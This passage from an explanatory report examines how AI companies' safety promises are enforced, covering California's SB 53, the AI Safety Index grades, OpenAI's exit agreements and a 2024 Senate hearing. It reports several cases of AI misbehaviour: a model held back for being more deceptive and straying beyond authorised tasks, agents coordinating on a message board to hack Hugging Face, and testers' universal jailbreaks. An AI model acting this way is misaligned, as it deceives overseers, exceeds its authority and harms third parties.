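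If a broken promise can lead to a lawsuit, even a careful company's lawyers will want it to make fewer promises. A legal document with few promises is therefore poor evidence of weak safety work, but it does mean the state is enforcing less than the public may think.

Precise promises are easier to enforce but also easier to work around. In August 2025, before SB 53 was law, xAI said it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was meant for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, which could reflect real improvement or training aimed at the test.

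Google's vaguer promise to run new evaluations after any "material increase in performance" led to a longer argument. In February 2026 Google updated Gemini's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied. It later added that it had run further tests and found the update safe to launch. If so, Google may have kept its promise, but outsiders had only its word for this.

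### Reading what the frameworks promise

Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed seven criteria for grading safety frameworks in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), before any American law required such a framework. The criteria, each graded from A to F, cover whether the framework would be effective if followed, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can tell. SB 53 deals mainly with the last two. The paper did not grade any company, and many of its criteria depend on expert judgement.

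METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of a dozen companies. Most include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for model weights, safeguards for released models and conditions for halting deployment or development. Such a comparison helps readers spot missing topics, but two companies can both have a section on halting development even if only one specifies when it would halt.

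Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) on 65 criteria based on risk-management principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Few companies gave a numerical limit on the risk they would accept. Engineers in older industries can base such limits on decades of accidents, but critics can fairly ask whether anyone knows enough about AI to set them.

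In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Sam Coggins and colleagues sorted the framework's provisions by whether they demand, encourage, allow or forbid an action. They found that the framework calls for evaluation of only a small minority of known AI risks and allows the chief executive to approve the release of very dangerous systems. The title's claim is only about guarantees, and OpenAI could do a great deal of safety work that its framework does not require.

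One clause shows why the verbs matter. When OpenAI introduced that version of the framework in April 2025, it considered what it would do if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It wrote that "we may adjust our requirements". Suppose that this happens and OpenAI then lowers its safeguards:

| Wording | Has OpenAI broken its framework? |
|---|---|
| "We will keep our requirements" | Yes |
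| "We may adjust our requirements" | No |
| "We may adjust our requirements", but only on stated conditions | Only if it ignores a condition |

The word "may" makes the commitment optional, and "adjust" could only sensibly mean "lower". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. An attorney general could easily prove that OpenAI had failed to make a public acknowledgement, but would find it much harder to prove that an increase in risk was "meaningful", because OpenAI makes that judgement itself.

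Even a safeguard that a company has promised and put in place may not work well. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI disclosed that hired testers had found six "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably got past one of the model's main safeguards. Britain's AISI developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks were not serious enough to stop the release because it had other layers of protection. It may have been right, and it deserves credit for publishing the results, but SB 53 doesn't let the state overrule its decision.

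### A model that OpenAI held back

Companies do sometimes hold back a model that fails their internal standards. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

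A company gives up more by dropping a finished model than by publishing a framework, because it forgoes sales and loses time to competitors. OpenAI's decision to drop the model is good evidence that at least some of its safety tests could change a commercial decision. The loss was limited because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after its models' hacking, and a deceptive model might have embarrassed it or driven customers away.

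It is also unclear whether OpenAI acted because of a published promise. Jain referred to company standards, and if those go beyond OpenAI's published frameworks, SB 53 did not require the company to follow them. In that case, someone who read only the published documents could have underestimated OpenAI's caution in September, after perhaps overestimating it in February.

### Models below the threshold

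SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations because legislators wanted to reach the most advanced systems and spare smaller companies. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier.

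If Kaplan counted operations the way the law does, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are not "frontier models" under California law. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained, or begun to train, one model above the law's threshold. It would then still need a framework, but the framework would have to cover only its frontier models. For its other models, Anthropic would have no duty under SB 53 to publish a safety report at release or to report a critical incident, though the law encourages companies to report such incidents. The law's whistleblower protections are broader, covering dangers from any general-purpose model a frontier developer makes.

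The threshold becomes less useful as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a company needs 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model this year and a third as many to train an equally capable one next year. The second model would need about 0.67 × 10^26 and fall outside the definition, although it would be just as dangerous.

Anthropic has published long system cards anyway, so nothing suggests that it used the threshold to avoid disclosure. But outsiders can't tell which models the law covers. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models had typically been too high, so a reporter relying on them could have wrongly assumed that a model was covered. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions, and to consider whether people outside the company could verify them.

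### California reconsiders

The law's limits became clear after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 AI agents found a message board the models were using to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

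The threshold for a critical safety incident is high. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and other harm generally counts only if it is catastrophic. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also qualify, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. LawAI, a legal research group, thought it "far from clear" whether the hack was reportable under California, New York or Illinois law.

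OpenAI itself disclosed the incident. KQED reported that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. The public would not necessarily have learned anything from a report under SB 53, since these reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. The state will publish only anonymised totals and summaries, starting in 2027.

OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Like Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency, this has little effect on the company unless a stricter law results. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over its models' conduct, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In November he sued the company over the hack, which he blames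 on a lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The suit could make internal records public, as Musk's did, but a ruling on the hack would not necessarily settle what OpenAI owed the public when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

Two days after news of the lawsuit, the Governor of California (2026) announced recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*. The state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline standards. Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and could limit the use of AI to design its own successors. These are still proposals, but under them California would judge what a framework contains as well as whether the company follows it.

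Newsom had recently signed two related bills. SB 813 sets up a system for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Gallagher warns that auditing is of little use if the standard itself lacks substance.

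## The AI Safety Index and its letter grades

Reporters who don't have time to compare a dozen safety frameworks can use letter grades instead. The best-known grades come from the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute has published since 2024. According to the two-page summary of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, wants the index to create "reputational pressure" on companies and help policymakers tell real safety measures from empty commitments.

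An outside grade is more independent than most other signs that a company's safety claims are credible, because the company doesn't award it to itself. But the graders don't inspect companies' internal work, and mostly grade what the companies publish or choose to tell them.

### From evidence to a grade

The fourth edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies. The institute produced it in four steps:

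1. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, mostly from company documents but also from press reports and other groups' tests of the models.
2. They sent each company a survey of 35 questions on subjects that companies seldom publish much about, such as protection for whistleblowers. Five of the nine replied.
3. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew well. Each expert decided how much weight an indicator deserved.
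4. The institute turned the letters into numbers on the American school scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains.

The domain on safety frameworks, for example, has four indicators, which the institute took from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. They cover how a company identifies risks, when it considers a risk too high, what it does then and who is in charge. The institute's staff summarised each company's framework under these headings. On audits, they noted that Anthropic promises a roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, and that OpenAI promises outside audits of its security. They found no provision for audits in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

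The experts then gave one grade for the whole domain. No formula connects the evidence on audits to that grade, so a reader can't work out how much Anthropic's promise counted toward it. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese companies, have not published a framework but each got a D-, partly because the experts gave them credit for having safety teams. xAI, which has published one, got a D, only one step higher.

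xAI may have reason to complain about that grade. The experts worked from its framework of August 2025, not the December update, and criticised xAI for lacking provisions on governance, which California's law requires a framework to cover.

### The grades of summer 2026

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
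|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
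| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute says in its summary that no company scored above a C- in this category. That is true, but it makes the grades sound better than they are, since the highest in the table is a D+.

The overall letter grades depend heavily on rounding. A B- starts at 2.7 and a C+ at 2.3, and the institute appears to round every score down. The often-repeated finding that no company did better than a C+ holds only because Anthropic fell 0.04 of a point short of a B-. If the institute rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have a B-, OpenAI a C+, and only Mistral would fail.

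### Four weakened promises to pause

The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Anthropic had replaced its promise to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors were doing. OpenAI had allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a risky system. Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

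A defender of these changes could argue that if a careful company stops alone, a careless one will take the lead. The experts answered that no company will stop if each waits for the others.

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework nevertheless rose from a C+ to a B- between the last two editions. The experts considered the framework the most detailed and liked its promise of outside review. They may be right, but a reader who saw only the higher grade would assume that Anthropic's promises had become stronger.

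### What moved between editions

Anthropic's score has hardly changed in a year, while the scores of several companies below it have changed a lot. The table compares the latest scores with those in the two editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
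| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

Between the last two editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. These changes partly reflect what the companies did. Meta published a more detailed framework in April 2026 and ran more internal and external tests. The experts criticised xAI for "gaping holes" in its testing and for sexual images of children generated by Grok.

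But of the two companies, only xAI answered the institute's survey in 2025, and only Meta did in 2026. In both editions, the five companies that answered took the top five places.

Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, where xAI fell from a C to a D. In governance, where xAI fell from a D to an F, three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing, and Google DeepMind supplied details of its whistleblowing policy through the survey. Companies with good practices have more reason to answer, so not answering is some evidence of weaker practices. But xAI's grades probably fell partly because the experts had less information than before.

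DeepSeek's score is even harder to explain by the company's conduct. It nearly tripled and then fell by more than half within a year, though DeepSeek had no published framework and answered neither of the last two surveys. In the winter edition, the experts praised Chinese companies for practices that Chinese law requires, and they may have given those practices less weight in 2026.

The method also changed slightly. The institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and the panel lost two members and gained one. OpenAI slipped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03. If all seven experts grade a domain, one expert changing a single grade by one full letter moves a company's overall score by 1/(7 × 6) ≈ 0.024. So OpenAI's lower grade is almost no evidence that its safety work got worse.

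### How reporters used the grades

Coverage of the 2026 edition rarely presented the ranking as good news for the winner. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* led with the weakened promises and noted that Anthropic came first but "received only a C+ overall". Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) also led with the promises, and its headline and one-line description included no grades or company names. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) put the low grades first, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East put both Anthropic's first place and its C+ in the headline.

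The French news agency AFP opened its story with Anthropic's first place, then added that the industry was failing on existential threats. The version eNCA published, *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, describes all nine companies as failing on existential threats, but three had a D or D+. It also swaps two companies' positions, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, although its second paragraph correctly places DeepSeek just behind xAI, which was seventh.

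Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, described first-ranked Anthropic as "the safest AI company in the world" to contrast its ranking with criticism of its military work. The index can't support that description because it covered only nine companies, leaving out Microsoft and Amazon, among others. It also ranked the companies relative to each other, so first place doesn't show that a company is safe.

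In the detailed findings, a single expert judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute's summary attributed this criticism to "reviewers" and applied it to all four companies, and Axios then attributed it to "the panel".

Axios was otherwise the most careful. It explained the method, named the companies that had ignored the survey, and told readers that the institute had long campaigned on AI risk and that several of the experts shared its concerns. The NPR item's description called the index a "third-party review", which is accurate but leaves out the institute's campaigning.

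Coverage of the previous edition also stressed failure. Fortune (2025) focused on the Ds and Fs for existential safety, and The Philadelphia Inquirer ran a Reuters story under the headline *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025). The institute itself has promoted the contest between companies. It titled its press release for the summer 2025 edition *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025).

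Clear examples of legislators citing the grades are hard to find, even though one of the institute's aims is to help policymakers. The grades may have more influence inside the companies. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", but he is not a neutral judge.

### Objections to the index

Bad grades help the institute promote its cause. It replies that the graders are independent experts who volunteered, and that it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. It also publishes the evidence they saw. But it keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the panel broadly agreed or one severe member lowered a company's grade.

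Some of the experts are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur, for example, is president of Encode, the group whose Nathan Calvin publicly rejected OpenAI's reading of its own framework in February 2026. The institute also organised a 2025 statement against building superintelligence, and one indicator records whether a company endorsed it.

A strict panel affects the grades more than the ranking. If every expert marked half a letter too low, all nine companies would look worse but would mostly stay in the same order. Reporters who lead with "only a C+" are therefore relying on the panel's standards, which people less worried about AI might not share. However, differences in what companies disclose can distort the ranking more easily than the grades.

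The Future of Life Institute concedes much of the objection about disclosure. It acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, has to assume official reports are truthful, and can't assess how well companies protect their model weights. Half the indicators for information sharing concern voluntary acts such as signing the Seoul commitments or the European code, so a reporter who cites both a company's signatures and its grade is partly counting the same evidence twice. The institute also concluded that stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", even though its index gives companies credit for signing them.

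The index also uses evidence beyond what companies say about themselves. Its domain on current harms includes reported incidents and tests that other organisations ran on the models. Meta's grade in that domain fell from a D+ to a D- even as its overall score rose.

Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises companies with open models. It argues that customers can download and change these models and add the safety controls they need. The objection is partly fair, because one indicator concerns stopping customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once they have the model. But the objection doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework, since Meta's framework covers open releases. Tegmark told AFP that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer.

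### Other ratings

Other ratings partly agree with the index. The audit of the White House commitments ranked the same three companies highest, but it also relied on company documents, so it shares the index's main weakness.

SaferAI publishes its own ratings of companies' frameworks. If they match the index's grades for that domain, they only weakly confirm those grades, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. The institute also used AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, to track the companies' safety research. Agreement among the three ratings may therefore be much weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations.

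Ratings can also seem to conflict when they use different scales. Stelling and colleagues scored frameworks against fixed criteria, and the highest score was 35%, which would be an F in most American schools. The institute's experts made an overall judgement instead and gave their top framework a B-. A reporter could therefore cite a published rating to call the industry's best framework either a failure or above average.

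## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 Senate hearing of former insiders

Employees see a company's safety work directly, while graders have to infer it from what the company publishes. A reporter can ask former employees whether a safety team got its computing power or whether a release skipped a review. Until May 2024, however, OpenAI's former employees had a strong financial reason not to answer.

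### How the agreements worked

Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed that month that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. According to the passages quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the agreement lasted for life, and a former employee would break it just by admitting that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned.

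The pressure built up in stages:

1. OpenAI paid its staff partly in units tied to its profits. Many employees earned more from these than from their salaries, and they could sell the units only at sales that the company organised.
2. New employees signed paperwork that required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. If they didn't, OpenAI would cancel their units, including the vested ones.
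3. A general release usually means only that someone gives up the right to sue, so new employees tended not to give the clause much thought.
4. When they left, OpenAI presented them with a release that also contained the lifelong promise not to criticise it.

Employees therefore accepted the penalty when they joined but did not see what they had to sign until they were leaving. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

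Daniel Kokotajlo, who later counted the departures from OpenAI's safety staff, refused to sign the exit agreement. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), he had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake.

### What Altman said he knew

The day after Piper's first article, Sam Altman apologised on X. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have been in any document. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

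Four days later, Piper's second article for Vox cast doubt on that last statement. It drew on leaked documents, including the incorporation papers of the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. Altman had signed these papers, dated 10 April 2023, which gave the holding company almost arbitrary power over former employees' stakes. Gizmodo concluded that the documents "suggest Altman did know".

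Altman's signature on the incorporation papers shows that he had the chance to know about the threat. Those papers were not the exit agreement itself, and chief executives sign many long legal documents that they haven't read closely. But other senior executives had signed documents with similar threats, so the clause wasn't the work of a junior lawyer. Either Altman knew about the threat or he approved the power behind it without noticing, and neither is reassuring in someone who asks the public to trust his company's internal controls.

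His claim that OpenAI never took back any equity may well be true, but it does little to answer the complaint. If the threat persuaded people to sign, OpenAI had no need to carry it out.

OpenAI told Vox that it would not cancel anyone's equity for refusing to sign an exit agreement, and within a week Bloomberg reported that the company was releasing most former employees from their promises not to criticise it. OpenAI changed its policy this quickly because Piper had the documents, and it could not call the agreements a misunderstanding when reporters could read them.

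### Why silence had meant so little

Before May 2024, an outsider could have taken some comfort from the fact that few former employees complained. The agreements made that silence much less informative. Suppose that 100 people have left a company and that half of them have serious worries about safety:

| | Worried leavers who speak out | Leavers who stay silent | Share of the silent who are worried |
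|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is free to speak | 30 of 50 | 70 | 29% |
| Speaking costs them their equity | 5 of 50 | 95 | 47% |

A leaver's silence is moderately good news in the first case, but an outsider can learn almost nothing from it in the second, since half of all leavers were worried to begin with. The secrecy clause made this worse, because outsiders who didn't know about the agreements would have read the silence as if everyone were free to speak, and been falsely reassured.

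When Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI, six months after voting to dismiss Altman, he said only that he was moving to a project that was "very personally meaningful" to him. Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice* raised the exit agreements as a possible reason for the bland statement. Outsiders could not tell whether the agreements were the reason, or whether he had nothing more to say or wanted to leave on good terms.

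The agreements also affected how much a former employee's criticism showed about their sincerity. Kokotajlo was prepared to give up a fortune to keep his freedom to criticise OpenAI, which is evidence that he meant what he said. After OpenAI released its former employees from the agreements, critics risked less money by speaking, so their willingness to speak was weaker evidence that they were sincere. Silence became somewhat better evidence that a former employee was content.

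### A letter, a complaint and questions from senators

Jan Leike's posts about OpenAI's safety culture appeared in the same week as Piper's first article. On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They asked companies to:

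- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop punishing critics through their equity
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

Eleven of the 13 signers were current or former OpenAI employees. The four who still worked there signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any AI company to sign by name.

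The signers gave almost no details of wrongdoing. Platformer noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer offered the exit agreements as one explanation for the lack of detail. That is plausible, but anyone with a weak case could give the same explanation.

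In July the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements could discourage employees not only from criticising the company in public but also from reporting to federal regulators. The allegation about regulators is more serious, because American law forbids companies to obstruct reports to the commission. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

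The five senators who asked about OpenAI's computing pledge that month also asked the company to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. Altman replied on 1 August that OpenAI had cancelled those terms in May. This answer was clearer than the one about computing power, perhaps because the documents were already public.

### Four insiders before the Senate

On 17 September 2024, Richard Blumenthal's subcommittee, which had heard Altman ask for a licensing agency 16 months earlier, took sworn testimony from four people who had worked inside the companies. Justin Hendrix's transcript of the hearing, published by Tech Policy Press, records these main claims:

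- **Helen Toner**, an OpenAI board member from 2021 to 2023, said that Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the deployment safety board.
- **William Saunders**, who had researched alignment at OpenAI for three years, said that release dates came first and determined how much safety work the company did. He also said that weak internal security had for long periods left OpenAI's most advanced models open to theft by its own staff.
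- **Margaret Mitchell**, formerly of Google and one of the inventors of the model card, said that companies usually left their responsible-AI teams out of critical decisions.
- **David Evan Harris**, who had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Meta, said that trust and safety teams had shrunk dramatically across the industry and that the two he had worked on no longer existed.

In her written testimony, Toner (2024) summed up her time on OpenAI's board as a lesson in "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

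Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, read out Altman's 2023 statement that OpenAI conducts extensive testing and brings in outside experts before releasing any new system, and asked Toner whether it was accurate. Although Toner had voted to dismiss Altman, she answered that it was "possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way". She said the question was how much testing was enough, and who decided. By her account, Altman's statement could be called literally accurate, but senators could not tell from it whether a bad test result could delay a launch.

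After Harris described the shrinking teams, Blumenthal said that "the measure of their commitment" to safeguards was how much companies invested in such teams. Later in the hearing, Mitchell gave him a reason to doubt that measure when she said it was helpful for companies to have these teams "so that they can tell senators that they have them".

Harris also told the senators a story he had heard at two or more of the largest technology companies. In the story, regulators are a bear chasing a group of runners, and the bear eats the slowest, so a company needs only to point to a competitor that is doing worse. If companies do think this way, a ranking such as the AI Safety Index would mostly put pressure on those near the bottom. Blumenthal, the chairman, responded that "all of the tech companies" were engaged in this strategy, which went well beyond what Harris had said. In earlier hearings,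 senators had similarly dropped caveats from the industry's claims.

Hawley explained in his opening remarks why he believed the witnesses. He said the executives who had testified before "always seem to have a very significant financial interest" in what they said, while the insiders had less of one. But the testimony was also useful to him and Blumenthal, who had already drafted a framework for AI legislation that included licensing and an independent oversight body. When Harris praised the framework, Senator Richard Durbin replied, "I was hoping you would say that." The senators spent much of the remaining time on deepfakes, privacy, journalists' pay and images of child abuse, and nobody asked Saunders a follow-up question about the security weaknesses.

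Reporters emphasized different parts of the testimony. TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* led with artificial general intelligence, although Mitchell had told the senators that she did not know what human-level intelligence would mean for an AI system. Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024) led with the whistleblower protection law that its readers wanted.

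### How the claims have held up

More than two years later, it is possible to check some of what the witnesses said.

| Claim | Later evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI threatened leavers' equity to stop them criticising it (Saunders) | Leaked documents had already shown this, and Altman had apologised for the provision. | Corroborated |
| The Superalignment team struggled to get resources (Saunders) | Fortune's six sources and the New Yorker's figures agree. | Corroborated, though OpenAI says it never promised the computing power to one team |
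| Microsoft launched GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval (Toner) | Rosie Campbell gave the same account under oath in 2026. | Corroborated |
| Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes (Toner, in an earlier statement that Hawley quoted) | Mira Murati's testimony and Sutskever's memos point the same way. Altman denies being dishonest. | Disputed |
| Companies had made "very little clear progress" on the White House commitments (Harris) | The later audit gave the 16 signers between 13% and 83% for what they disclosed. | Disputed, and too sweeping for the leading companies |
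| Hundreds of employees could have stolen OpenAI's best models (Saunders) | Nobody appears to have published an independent check. | Untested |
| OpenAI could not fully carry out its safety commitments before launching GPT-4o (Toner, citing concerns inside the company) | Toner had left the board by then and relied on other people's accounts. | Untested |
| There was at least a 10% chance of catastrophically dangerous AI within about three years (Saunders) | The three years end in September 2027. | Untested |

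Microsoft's earlier denial doesn't necessarily conflict with Toner's claim about India. Microsoft denied releasing a model without proper testing, while Toner said it had released one without the board's approval. A company could test a model thoroughly and still release it without approval.

Sutskever's memos about Altman contained about 70 pages of internal messages, personnel documents and commentary, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of the New Yorker's 2026 investigation. Toner and Tasha McCauley thought the memos confirmed concerns they already had. An outside inquiry followed Altman's reinstatement and might have settled the dispute over his honesty, but thezvi points out in *OpenAI #16* that OpenAI never released a report of it.

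Saunders's 10% estimate will be hard to prove wrong, because he thought it most likely that nothing terrible would happen by September 2027. His written statement is easier to compare with events. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he warned of systems that could carry out cyberattacks autonomously and said that he and other former employees doubted OpenAI would be ready in time. Less than two years later, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, where Mitchell was working when she testified. The incident shows that senators would have been wrong to dismiss this warning as science fiction, though it doesn't confirm his broader forecast about artificial general intelligence.

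### Whether to believe insiders

Insiders are worth hearing mainly because they can report things that nobody else knows. Saunders knew about OpenAI's security because he had worked at the company. Outsiders reading its published material would have found only a description of its defences, which earned it credit in the audit of the White House commitments. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can have a sound policy and still leave gaps in practice.

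Insiders who speak out also face risks, even without an exit agreement. Mitchell described a potential whistleblower as alone against a rich company with lawyers ready to punish her smallest mistake. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but other employees will notice the risk of objecting either way.

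Former insiders who testify at a hearing are a poor sample of a company's staff. Blumenthal introduced his witnesses as people who had left over safety, and contented employees have little reason to leave or to testify. In November 2023 the vast majority of OpenAI's employees were ready to quit unless Altman came back, and nobody at the hearing spoke for them. Their loyalty is weak evidence too, because they held equity in the company. In *Openness on OpenAI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had worked with OpenAI, describes the people he met there as earnest and "dead serious" about getting AI right, though he acknowledges that he mostly met those concerned with safety. He also thinks it fair to ask whether good intentions can survive bad incentives, which was Toner's point.

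Each insider also saw only part of the company. Toner, for instance, sat on the board and depended on what executives told her. She was also a party to the dispute over Altman. When she testified about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, she praised the idea and relayed other people's concerns about whether the company was following it.

Some critics have since joined or founded competitors. Leike went to Anthropic, which benefits when OpenAI looks careless. But he might equally have gone there because he believed his criticism of OpenAI, so his new job is a reason to look for supporting evidence rather than ignore him.

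An insider's knowledge also goes out of date. By the time of the hearing, Saunders had been gone from OpenAI for seven months and Toner for about ten, and Harris had left Meta the year before. A reporter who quotes the security claim in 2026 is describing OpenAI as it was in early 2024 or earlier, and the company may have fixed the problem since.

These objections matter less when an insider describes something that others can check. Anyone could compare Saunders's account of the exit agreement with the leaked documents, but accepting his opinion that OpenAI would not be ready for more dangerous models meant trusting his judgement and motives.

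### The law since the hearing

Toner told the senators that existing whistleblower laws might not protect AI employees, since many of the practices that worried them were legal. California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, but Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

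In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader measure, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, on 15 May 2025, with five co-sponsors from both parties. Three of them, Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Amy Klobuchar, had questioned the witnesses at the 2024 hearing, and a fourth, Brian Schatz, had led the letter to Altman. In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Grassley's office gave the chilling effect of restrictive exit agreements as a reason for the bill.

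The bill would protect an employee who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal law already applies this standard to government employees, while private-sector protections mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. The employee would only need to reasonably believe that the danger was real. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to force retaliation disputes into private arbitration, where the public would learn little about them.

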